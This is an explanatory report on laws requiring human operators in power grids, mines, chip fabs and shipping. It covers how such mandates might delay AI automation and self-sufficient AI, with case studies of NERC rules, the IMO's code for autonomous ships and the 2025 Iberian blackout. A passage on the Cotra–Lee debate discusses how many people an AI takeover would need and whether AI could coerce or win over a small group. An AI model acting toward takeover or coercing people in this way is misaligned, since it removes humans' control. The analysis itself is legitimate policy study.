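# Legal Mandates for Human Operators in Power Grids, Mines, Chip Fabs and Shipping

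## What a human-operator mandate requires, and when it restrains AI

An operator mandate is a legal rule that a human must run, supervise, attend or answer for a facility or vessel. These mandates apply in electricity grid control rooms, in nuclear plants, on ships and in mines. Most are older than modern AI and were written with ordinary industrial dangers in mind, such as a runaway hoist, a gas leak or a ship without a lookout. Legislatures pass the statutes, and agencies write detailed regulations under them. At sea, the crew comes under the law of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered.

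*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes how infrastructure companies already use AI to monitor equipment, predict breakdowns and advise staff. Some automation also acts without a human. The paper's example is grid load balancing, which happens within milliseconds, faster than any person could manage. An operator mandate rarely prevents these uses. It may become an obstacle when a company wants operational autonomy, meaning a system that runs the whole facility, even during faults and emergencies, with no human deciding or acting.

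### Why power, mines, chips and ships

These sectors belong together because AI systems physically depend on them. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) projects about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. The agency also reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and expects it to last at least through the end of 2027. Prices for many of the metals that AI hardware needs have spiked, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). Ships carry over 80% of world merchandise trade, according to *Stormy seas for global shipping* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body.

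Disruptions to these industries affect AI at different speeds. A data centre that loses grid power stops once its batteries and generators run out. If a mine or a shipping route closes, existing chips keep working, and the shortage of new chips comes later.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, described what she called "self-sufficient AI". This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. The work would include mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, constructing buildings to hold them and keeping the power on. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years.

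### Five kinds of mandate

A "human in the loop" can play many different roles, though people often speak of keeping one there as a single requirement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) warns regulators against adding a human carelessly, without choosing among those roles. Operator mandates also vary, and it helps to sort them into five kinds. The US federal safety standards for surface metal and nonmetal mines contain an example of each, and are available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Several of the examples concern hoists, the winding machines that carry people up and down a shaft.

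| Kind of mandate | What it fixes | Example from the US mine standards |
|---|---|---|
| Credential rule | Who may fill a post | A hoist operator needs a physician's certificate of fitness from the past 12 months |
| Staffing minimum | How many qualified people must be on duty | Every shift must have at least one person trained in first aid |
| Presence rule | Where the person must be | A qualified operator of a manual hoist must stay within hearing of the signal device while anyone is underground |
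| Responsible-person rule | Who must answer for the operation | The mine must name someone with responsibility for its written safety programme on mobile equipment |
| Manual-control rule | What a human must be able to do to the machine | Each electric hoist must have a hand switch for emergency braking, within the operator's reach |

A credential rule limits who may do the job. By itself, it doesn't limit how many sites one person may watch, or from where. The State of Oklahoma's certification rules for waterworks and wastewater operators, for instance, define "available" as on site or able to be contacted. A presence rule is much more expensive because it requires someone at each site. Suppose a company has 50 small plants that run day and night. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If the law requires only a credential, and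 software lets one person watch all 50 plants, the company needs about five licensed staff. If the law also requires a licensed person at each plant, it needs 210.

A staffing minimum requires a company to keep paying a crew even if automation takes over most of the work. A responsible-person rule adds almost nothing to labour costs. The mine example is mild, since the named person only has to evaluate and update a document; a harsher version would make someone personally liable for the whole operation. Such a rule restrains AI because someone must agree to answer for what the machine does, and that person may well insist on checks first. A manual-control rule restrains the design, because engineers must include a way to stop the machine or take it over that works when other things have failed.

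None of these rules alone forbids software from making the decisions. The strict cases combine several of them, as with drones. According to Borson and Xu's *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration had made no provision for truly autonomous flight as of 2022. It required a certified remote pilot who had ultimate command, was responsible for the aircraft's operation and could take over manually. One person thus satisfied a credential rule, a responsible-person rule and a manual-control rule without being on board.

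Borson and Xu conclude from aviation, cars and medical devices that an autonomous system falls under the rules of the sector it enters, so a self-driving car is regulated as a car and a diagnostic program as a medical device. If that holds for heavy industry, an AI system in a mine or a control room will mostly be governed by the older law of mines and control rooms. General AI statutes may add less than expected. Sharma and Pursiainen read the European Union's AI Act as leaving fully automated operation of critical infrastructure lawful, provided people can oversee it.

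### Duties that lapse when people leave

Some mandates apply only while people are working at the site, and their wording usually makes this clear. Under the US mine standards, a competent person must examine each working place at least once a shift "before miners begin work in that place". A person able to take charge in an emergency must be in attendance "when persons are working at the mine". The hoist rules, one for manual hoists and one for automatic hoists, both apply "while any person is underground". If machines do all the work below and nobody is underground, the duty to keep a hoist operator available no longer applies.

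The federal process safety standard, the main US workplace rule on highly hazardous chemicals, exempts "normally unoccupied remote facilities". When the state of Alaska asked about a water plant that used chlorine in one-ton cylinders, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA 1998) ruled that the exemption applied, even though staff visited every day. Nobody worked there permanently. Staff drove over from a site about four miles away for 1.5 person-hours a day, plus longer weekly and monthly visits, a total of roughly 14 or 15 person-hours a week.

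The exemption makes sense because the standard protects employees. The eCFR text defines a catastrophic release by the serious danger it poses to employees in the workplace, so if a site has no employees, the standard has nobody to protect there, however much chlorine remains. Other laws deal with danger to the neighbours. A duty triggered by human presence can therefore reward automation, since a company that removes its workers from a site escapes the duty and also saves their wages. But the exemption covers only remote facilities, so a plant next door to an occupied one would not qualify by dismissing its staff, and under the mine standards, the duties return as soon as a repair crew goes in.

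### Rules about means and rules about results

Whether a machine can take a human's place also depends on how the regulator wrote the rule. A prescriptive rule specifies the means, while a performance-based rule specifies the result and lets the company choose the means. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) illustrates the second approach with vegetation beside a railway. A loose rule requires that the vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", and a tight one requires that it stay at least three feet from the track. Under either rule, the railway decides how to control the vegetation, whereas an order to mow every month would be prescriptive.

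The US mine standards contain both kinds of rule. A mine must have "a suitable communication system" for getting help in an emergency, and it can use any technology that works. It must also have at least two approved methods of signaling between the shaft and the hoist room, one of which must be a telephone or speaking tube, even if a better device becomes available.

Most operator mandates, like the speaking-tube requirement, prescribe a means of achieving safety. In a mine, the aim is to bring the miners up safely, and the rule requires a human operator to do it. Prescriptive rules work well enough when a risk is fairly stable and common to all the companies they cover, a point that The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design* takes from Coglianese's later work. They work less well when the best means is changing, as it may be once software can do an operator's job. Under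 a performance-based rule, the applicant could try to show that a plant reaches the required level of safety without an operator.

A performance-based rule can allow operation without people, but proving that a system meets the standard is harder than writing the standard, and could keep a company from operating that way for years. Coglianese and Nash point out that some performance standards rest on predictions, such as computer simulations of a nuclear plant, because nobody can wait for enough real accidents to measure. If the regulator then prescribes how to run the simulation, or has to approve it, much of the rigidity of a prescriptive rule returns.

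### Needing people and having to have them

Most of these facilities would keep their staff today even if every operator mandate were repealed. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss the practical reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, expects that for many tasks a robot will do 99% of the work while a person stays on for the rest. For a mine in Chile, that person has to be in Chile. Lee also suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the factories might take decades, because so much of the knowledge was never written down. Cotra is more optimistic about how fast AI could learn such things, but guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems.

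No statute creates that kind of dependence, and repealing one would not end it. The Alaskan chlorine plant is a small example: the process safety standard did not apply there, and workers still drove out every day to check the equipment. The reverse can happen too. On an automatic hoist the machine does the operator's routine work, and the US mine standards still call for a competent operator at or near it while anyone is below. (They do relax the duty a little. The operator of a manual hoist must be within hearing of the signal at all times, whereas the operator of an automatic one need only be "readily available".)

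A mandate therefore restrains AI only during the period when a machine could do the job and the law still insists on a human. Let *M* be the date on which a machine could do the job profitably if the law allowed it, and *L* the date on which the law stops requiring the human. Then:

$$\text{years added} = \max(0,\ L - M)$$

Suppose a country requires a qualified supervisor at every mine and repeals the rule in 2028. Machines that can run a mine, including during breakdowns, become cheaper than people only in 2036. *L* − *M* is −8, so the rule added zero years. The mine would have needed people until 2036 even without it.

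Suppose the same country requires two certified operators in every grid control room. Software could do their job profitably from 2030, but parliament doesn't repeal the rule until 2037, so this time the mandate delays automation by seven years.

An AI industry that wanted to do without people would need to automate both the mine and the control room. It would have to wait until 2036 for the mining machines even if there were no mandates, and with the mandates it would have to wait until 2037 for the control room. The rule therefore delays the grid company by seven years but the whole chain by only one. A long legal delay in one sector may matter very little for self-sufficient AI if the machines needed in another sector are slow to arrive.

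The word "profitably" matters in the formula because a machine may work well years before it is profitable. Lee describes Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which already seemed to work well six years earlier but are still not everywhere, and guesses that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins held them back. Anyone who dated *M* from the first good demonstration would blame the law for delays caused by economics.

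A mandate can end through repeal or, at a particular site, through a waiver or exemption. Where several mandates cover one facility, *L* is the date the last one ends. For a presence-triggered duty, *L* is the day the last worker leaves, so the duty adds little or nothing.

The formula ignores how the two dates affect each other. If the law forbids trials without staff, developers learn more slowly and investors have less reason to fund the work, so *M* moves later and the formula understates the delay. A working machine can also hasten a change in the rules, because companies can show it to the regulator when they ask for one.

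The formula counts the years until a facility may lawfully run without a human, but under Cotra's definition, AI is self-sufficient if the machines would carry on after the humans died. If the law requires a licensed operator beside a control system that never needs help, the plant would keep running if the operator died, even though it could not lawfully do so. Such a mandate delays lawful operational autonomy but not self-sufficiency. It would delay self-sufficiency only if the company, having to pay for people anyway, never bought the machines to replace them. Cotra allows for a similar case, in which humans keep building and maintaining power plants themselves and AI systems clever enough to do the work lack the robots to do it.

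## Three views of what the rules do

Suppose that in 2032 software can run a power plant for less than a human crew costs. Some researchers expect safety law to delay its use for a long time, while others expect a delay of a couple of years at most. Some regulators and shipping companies care more about the type of rule than the length of the delay. They would replace crew requirements with rules that let an owner show that a ship or plant is safe without a crew.

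### The rules are a real brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that safety already limits how fast AI spreads. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They think AI may transform the economy, but that this will take decades and people can stay in control of it. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them, because methods can improve quickly while use lags far behind.

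In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways in which organisations use software to predict what a person will do and then make decisions about that person, such as how to treat someone who might commit another crime. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because it's hard to test a complicated model for every situation in which it will be used. Their example is a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a medical software company. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made the tests far too easy.

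Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from evidence like this that "there are already extremely strong safety-related speed limits in highly consequential tasks". Regulators often enforce these limits, for instance through the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices or the EU's AI Act. Narayanan and Kapoor even find it credible that the rules on high-risk AI are burdensome enough to cause "runaway bureaucracy".

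The need for safety also slows learning. AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken over two decades, because developers could expand each round of road driving only as far as safety allowed. Running a power grid is more like driving than chess in this respect, since nobody will let software learn by causing blackouts.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect competition between companies to override safety rules. Companies in mining, steamboats and aviation once competed by cutting corners on safety, but in their account this stopped when regulation made the companies pay for the harm. They think the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence.

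It's less clear how far this applies to operator mandates. The 50 uses concern decisions about individuals, and a hospital may avoid a new model because its doctors distrust it, regardless of the law. Distrust delays *M*, the date when the machine becomes profitable, but only a legal requirement delays *L*. Narayanan and Kapoor count both as speed limits. Their closest example is nuclear reactor control, where narrow automatic tools handle tasks too fast for people and humans keep control of the whole system. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, they "might be completely right about diffusion", but slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not the technology. That objection does not affect their claim about safety rules.

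Seafarers' unions want to keep the rules that slow automation and strengthen them in law. Nautilus International, a union for maritime professionals, prepared a motion on AI for a British trade union conference in March 2026. According to McPherson's *Young members urged to support Union's campaign*, the motion calls for a legally guaranteed "human in the loop" wherever AI influences safety-critical decisions, and for a statutory right to retraining during working hours. Martyn Gray, the union's director of organising, said the aim was to "prevent a total automation of safety critical roles". The union is worried about accidents and about whether young officers will have careers.

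The unions have also pressed their case at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that makes shipping rules, during its work on a code for autonomous ships. Nautilus International's *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee* (2025) reports that the committee decided, as the union had urged, that the master must be aboard an autonomous ship if anyone else is. The committee postponed deciding whether one master could command several ships.

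The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) wanted to postpone the question of whether several ships could share one master. It is listed as a co-sponsor, with a shipmasters' federation and several European governments, of a German draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). The draft would keep the existing principles of safe manning, leave the study of shared masters to a later trial phase, and require enough qualified remote operators to cover every watch. Sharing masters could save owners a lot of money, since an owner with ten uncrewed ships could pay one master instead of ten.

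The fullest union case comes from Christian Spain of American Maritime Officers, who testified to a committee of the US Congress on behalf of four unions. Spain pointed out that ships have a duty to help people in distress, which may mean providing manpower or shelter. Crews also repair breakdowns far from port and put out booms to contain oil spills. Officers avoid collisions partly by predicting how other ships will behave, so Spain wanted autonomous ships to follow the existing collision rules rather than a separate set. It's also unclear whether courts, which can imprison a master today, would imprison a programmer, or how they would reach a remote operator in a country with no extradition treaty.

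Spain also told the committee that hardly any of the largest shipowners expect to run ships without seafarers in the coming decades, because they doubt the technology's reliability and fear the cost of a breakdown with no crew aboard. If that's right, shipowners would keep crews for commercial reasons and the law would add little, which counts against the view that the rules are what holds automation back.

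Not all seafarers oppose autonomous ships. Researchers interviewed 17 seafarers for a study that the ITF published with two Korean institutes. ITF's *Shipping can be greener, safer and more efficient if technological change worker-led* (2023) reports that they saw autonomous ships as a chance to solve some of the industry's problems, provided crew expertise stayed central to decisions.

### The rules will give way

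Cotra accepts that law, culture and physical bottlenecks will slow AI down, but doubts they will delay its widespread use within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the raw capabilities exist. She says this in a footnote to her January 2026 essay and calls the matter an open research problem. Her estimate covers all three obstacles together, so the delay from law alone may be shorter.

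Cotra gives several reasons. The AI industry is not a heavily regulated business that sells to consumers, and its culture favours new technology. AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can try to take over that part of the supply chain. If the last necessary capabilities take several more years to arrive, earlier AI systems will already be running much of the industry, so companies can adopt the newer systems quickly. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years.

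These reasons fit AI laboratories and chip designers better than mines or power plants. Operator mandates mostly protect workers, neighbours and other ships, so they apply whether or not the company sells to consumers. An AI company that buys a mine no longer has to rely on a reluctant supplier, but it takes on the mine's legal duties. For Cotra's estimate to hold for mines and power plants, governments would have to change or waive the rules quickly.

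They might do so if they expected to lose a great deal by waiting. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they offer as a rough note, Davidson and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe how such losses could arise. They argue that once robots can build more robots, physical production could grow faster and faster, in roughly three stages.

| Stage | Who does the physical work | How fast production could grow |
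|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, with AI giving them advice in real time | A one-time increase of about tenfold |
| Fully autonomous robot factories | Robots, which also make more robots | Robot numbers double in something like a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Very small machines | Doubling in days or weeks |

The tenfold figure combines a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling as people move into manual work. Davidson and Hadshar list regulation among the things that could slow this stage. Most operator mandates would hardly conflict with it, though, because a licensed person could still sit at the controls and follow an AI system's instructions. The mandates would conflict with robot factories that have no people in them.

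By then a delay would leave a country far behind its rivals. If two countries start with equal numbers of robots, the numbers double every year, and one country's laws hold it back for three years, its rival ends up with eight times as many. Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling to speed up as robots get cheaper to make, which would widen the gap. They also think a country that leads in AI and robotics could gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival states will compete for the new weapons. A government facing that competition would have a strong reason to waive a staffing rule.

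Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason to expect such a race between countries. They argue that careless use of AI mainly causes accidents at home, so a government gains little by allowing it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power. They leave military AI out of their argument, but military advantage is a large part of what Davidson and Hadshar expect states to compete for.

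How soon any of this happens depends on the machines, and Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed mostly about them in their 2026 debate. Cotra's forecast for self-sufficient AI was ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee doubts that robots will soon match the human body. Hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a person can work for decades. Lee expects it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the hundred million or billion cheap, repairable robots that could replace people. Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle, especially in chip factories.

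Cotra replied that manufacturers already produce thousands of humanoid robots, which mainly need better AI to control them. On the unwritten knowledge, Cotra argued that companies will train AI on the work of chip technicians because it's profitable, and that AI systems will also get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error.

The debate hardly touches on law. Lee mentions regulatory approval once, along with building factories, as a reason Waymo's driverless taxis will take years to spread. If Lee's median estimate of 50 years is right, legislatures have that long to amend the rules before the machines are ready. Someone can therefore share Lee's doubts about robots and still agree with Cotra that law is not the main obstacle.

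In the same debate, Cotra explained why she wants to know how many people AI still needs, as well as when that number reaches zero. An AI takeover would need the cooperation of a great many people if AI systems depended on a million, but a small group that AI had coerced or won over might be enough if they depended on a few hundred or a few thousand. Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them cost-effectively, but that AI would need far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions.

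An operator mandate adds to Cotra's count only if the required operators do something the machines can't, such as restarting a plant after a failure.

### Proof of safety should replace the rules

The simplest argument for automating these jobs is that people get hurt doing them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in August 2024 that autonomous ships could reduce human error, take crews out of hazardous situations and help with a shortage of mariners. But US law generally requires or assumes that a ship has a crew on board and in control.

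A rule of that kind fits the machines that existed when legislators wrote it. An engine room needed an engineer on watch because someone had to notice a fault and fix it. If a new design detects the fault and switches to a second engine by itself, requiring an engineer there may no longer make anyone safer, and it can needlessly expose the engineer to dangerous machinery. Part 53, the US licensing rule for advanced nuclear reactors, draws on similar reasoning.

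Supporters of this approach want performance-based rules instead. The MASS Code, a voluntary code for autonomous ships that the IMO adopted in May 2026, is partly performance-based. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), autonomous ships should be as safe, secure and clean as people expect a conventional ship to be.

That sounds close to Spain's demand that autonomous ships meet "the same regulatory standards as manned vessels", but the two could lead to different outcomes. Spain wants the same rules, including the duty to help survivors. A regulator who asks only for the same level of safety might accept a ship that can't take anyone aboard, if it is much less likely to hit another vessel. Whether such a ship is acceptable depends on which harms the regulator counts, since removing the crew protects the crew but doesn't help swimmers or prevent oil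 from reaching the coast.

An applicant can make the case for a machine in several ways. Narayanan and Kapoor, who otherwise want strong safety regulation, list some that engineers already use. A fail-safe puts the system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker stops it when a reading passes a set limit. Designers can duplicate critical parts and check mathematically that the software meets its specification. Auditors can test the system before it goes into service, and people can monitor it afterwards and step in only when necessary.

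Proof from experience is much harder to get, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose conventional ships of some type have one serious accident per 100 ship-years, and an owner wants to show that autonomous ships do no worse. Write *λ* for the accident rate and *n* for the ship-years of operation. If accidents happen independently and the new ships have none, then to be 95% confident that their rate is below *λ* the owner needs

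$$n \ge \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

With *λ* = 0.01 that comes to about 300 ship-years. Japan told the IMO in 2026 that its autonomous ship project was running trials with four vessels. Four vessels would need 75 years without a serious accident, and a single accident would lengthen that. A fleet of 100 would need three years, but a regulator has to approve the fleet before having that evidence. In practice, regulators have to rely on simulations, tests of individual parts and records of near misses.

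Regulators can also collect evidence while people still supervise. The U.S. Coast Guard's June 2026 guidance, *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations*, says that experience from structured oversight will help the agency accommodate unmanned and remotely controlled ships safely. The IMO has also agreed to a period of gathering experience before making its code binding. The IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) says that One Sea, an industry group, wanted this period to include standardised data, a list of the barriers to new technology and strict deadlines. Others warned that the target date should not take priority over the quality of the rules.

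For now the shipping industry is not asking for ships without any human involvement. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones, which still depend on people "whether onboard or ashore". Kei is a vice president at ABS, which certifies ships and so has an interest in a system that relies on certificates. The shipowners' association BIMCO is taking part in work on whether conventions and national laws need to change so that autonomous ships can operate worldwide. BIMCO's *Autonomous Ships* also says that mariners will need new skills and that loneliness could be a problem on ships with smaller crews.

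So far, regulators are mainly relaxing the requirement to be on board. The legal scholar da Luz observes in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the code still makes a human master responsible for the ship but allows the master to work from a control centre on land. Of the five kinds of mandate, this weakens a presence rule but keeps a responsible-person rule.

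### What divides them

Much of the disagreement is about what the law requires. If most statutes require someone at the site around the clock, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the rules are a strong brake. If they require only a named person, who may be anywhere, an AI company can comply cheaply and Cotra's estimate of a couple of years looks too long. The answer probably differs between control rooms, reactors, ships, mines and chip factories, and between countries.

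A second issue is whether the person the law requires can control anything. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect that if a human must approve every action of an AI system, the human will usually become a rubber stamp or the system will lose to a less safe competitor. If this happens to operators in automated plants, the unions' rules preserve jobs without giving the public the protection the unions promise, which strengthens the argument for proof of safety. But if operators catch failures that the machines miss, removing them is dangerous, even if the machines have a good record in ordinary conditions.

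How long rules delay automation depends partly on how quickly the rules can change. The IMO hopes to bring a binding code for autonomous ships into force in 2032, and several delegations have suggested 2036 instead. If the technology is ready soon, either date suggests a delay of more than a couple of years. But the IMO needs agreement among many countries, and a single government that fears falling behind a rival could change the rules on its own territory much faster.

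Finally, new laws on AI might replace the older mandates. In a 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for improving the normal policymaking process and against extraordinary restrictions on what AI companies may release. Sector rules on operators are ordinary regulation. If a general AI law also required human oversight of critical facilities, repealing the rule for a mine or a ship might change little. Without such a law, the repeal could remove the only legal requirement for a human there.

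## Grid control rooms: who must be certified, and what already runs without them

A transmission control room runs the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to cities and large factories. Generation has to match demand at every moment because the network stores almost no energy. If generation falls short, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value, which is 60 hertz in North America and 50 hertz in Europe, China and India. Operators also have to keep voltages within limits and prevent lines from carrying so much current that they overheat and sag.

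Operators spend much of a shift preparing for the next failure. Software estimates the state of the network from thousands of measurements, then simulates the loss of each important line or generator. North American rules require such an assessment at least every 30 minutes, and many control rooms repeat it every few minutes. If losing one line would overload another, the operator looks for a remedy, such as switching a different line or telling a power station to reduce its output. In between, operators talk to field crews by phone, approve or postpone maintenance, and check whether wind, sunshine and demand are following the forecast.

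### What acts without a human

Machines already do the work that can't wait for a person.

| System | What it does | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Disconnect a faulty line, transformer or generator | About a tenth of a second |
| Automatic load shedding | Cuts off blocks of customers when the frequency falls too far | Under a second |
| Automatic generation control | Adjusts selected power stations to hold the frequency steady | Every few seconds |
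| Dispatch software | Calculates the cheapest safe output for each power station and sends it a new target | Every five minutes in US and Australian markets |

Engineers choose the settings for these actions in advance, and nobody approves each one individually. Operators watch the results and can override some of the actions. Most substations have no staff on site, since operators in a control room many miles away can open and close their switches. Solar farms usually run without staff on site, and operators at one remote centre may monitor dozens of them.

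People still make the slower decisions and the unusual ones, such as which lines can safely be out of service tomorrow, what to do when two alarms conflict, and how to restore the network after a blackout.

### The North American rule

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) sets out who may run the network in real time. The rule covers three kinds of organisation: reliability coordinators, which watch over a wide region; balancing authorities, which match generation to demand within their areas; and transmission operators, which run the lines. Some companies do more than one of these jobs.

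Each organisation must staff its "Real-time operating positions" with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. A reliability coordinator's staff need the broadest one, which covers eight areas of competence, including voltage control and emergency operations. The other two kinds of organisation can choose among three certificates. Operators earn a certificate by passing an exam and renew it every three years through continuing education that includes simulated emergencies.

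The standard doesn't cover power stations or local distribution, so a technician who runs a gas plant or a city's street wires doesn't need a NERC certificate. Congress excluded local distribution when it gave NERC's standards legal force. Reactor operators need a federal licence under separate nuclear law. Plant staff have a training rule, PER-006-1. According to Dahlgren's *PER-006 and You*, it applies to people who control a generator in real time and can receive instructions from the grid's operators. They must be trained on the protection systems that affect the output of the generators they run.

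PER-003-2 classifies any failure to put a certified person at a position as a severe violation, with no lesser grades. Companies must keep work schedules and copies of certificates for three years or since their last audit, whichever is longer. Congress set the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day in 2005, and inflation adjustments have since raised it to more than $1.5 million. Actual penalties are usually far smaller, and the company pays them rather than the operator.

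Of the five kinds of mandate, this is mainly a credential rule. It sets no staffing minimum. Auditors ask for a list of real-time positions, but the company draws it up. If better software lets a company merge two desks into one, it needs fewer certified people. A separate standard, PER-004-2, used to require reliability coordinators to have certified operators on duty at all hours. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved it in 2010, and NERC has since retired it as redundant.

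The rule is also cheap to obey. At 4.2 people per round-the-clock post, a control room with four desks needs about 17. If each costs the company $200,000 a year, the total is $3.4 million, which is very little for a company whose network serves millions of customers. Wages alone therefore give a company little reason to lobby against the mandate or to build software good enough to run the control room without operators.

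### How the rule became law

On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, and the control room operators didn't notice. For more than an hour they didn't realise how much trouble their network was in, while power lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The resulting blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario.

A joint US-Canadian task force blamed the blackout on overgrown trees and the operators' poor understanding of what was happening, and recommended making reliability standards compulsory. According to FERC, the task force also wanted operators, their supervisors and IT staff trained "to recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity". The blackout can therefore support arguments both for and against requiring human operators. The software failed, which is a reason to have people there, but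 the operators relied on the software and missed the failure.

NERC certified operators before 2003, but its rules were voluntary. The first numbered version of PER-003 took effect in April 2005, on the same day as NERC's *Operating Personnel Training* (2005), which required at least five days a year of training and drills with realistic simulated emergencies. That August, the Energy Policy Act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC approve reliability standards and makes them binding on the industry. The first set became enforceable in June 2007.

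### Europe, China, India and Canada

In Canada, each province decides whether to adopt the standards. NERC's certification rule has been mandatory in British Columbia since April 2020, with the same wording as the US version.

The European Union's guideline on transmission system operation, Regulation 2017/1485, covers training and certification in Articles 58 to 63. Each transmission company must train its real-time operators, and a representative of the company then certifies them. This in-house certification is the main difference from North America. A Spanish operator qualifies under the Spanish company's programme, and there is no common European exam. An operator without a certificate may not work unsupervised in the control room. Certificates last up to five years, though the company can extend them.

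China's State Council issued a regulation on grid dispatching in 1993 that requires duty staff to pass an examination and hold a certificate before they start work. It covers more people than PER-003 because it counts the duty staff of power plants and substations as part of the dispatching system. Plants and substations must obey the on-duty dispatcher's orders unless doing so would endanger people or equipment. Someone who breaks the rules can face disciplinary action or, in serious cases, prosecution, so the regulation is partly a responsible-person rule.

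India's 2010 grid code, which a new code replaced in 2023, went beyond credentials by calling for qualified people around the clock in the control rooms of load despatch centres, power plants and larger substations. Since the 2010s, however, POWERGRID, the national transmission company, has been running many of its substations remotely from a centre at Manesar, near Delhi, where many of its round-the-clock staff work.

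All these rules focus on the qualifications of the people in charge. They set no limit on how many decisions software may make.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies, set up an expert panel under Regulation 2017/1485 to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the worst blackout on the European power system in over 20 years.

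The cause was high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage. Generators and shunt reactors, which are large coils, can absorb some of the surplus.

Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. The higher voltage made other plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which pushed the voltage up again. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the times of the main disconnections, and POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers the minutes before them and the final seconds.

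| Time | Event | Seconds from the first major disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points | −57 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and 355 MW of generation goes with it | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
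| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, fails | 27 |

After the transformer near Granada disconnected, an operator could have done almost nothing, with 19 seconds to notice the loss, work out that the danger was high voltage, choose a remedy and carry it out. Connecting more shunt reactors in the minute before the loss might have helped, since about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. But staff had to switch the reactors by hand, and the panel found that this was too slow to connect the rest in time.

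Operators had more options earlier. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power swung back and forth across the network in two bouts of oscillation. Spanish and French operators calmed them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some of the shunt reactors because voltage was low during the oscillations. They then had about ten minutes in which they could have reconnected them all, but the need to do so is easier to see in hindsight. At the time, the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe, and pv magazine reports that operators had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what the generators were supplying.

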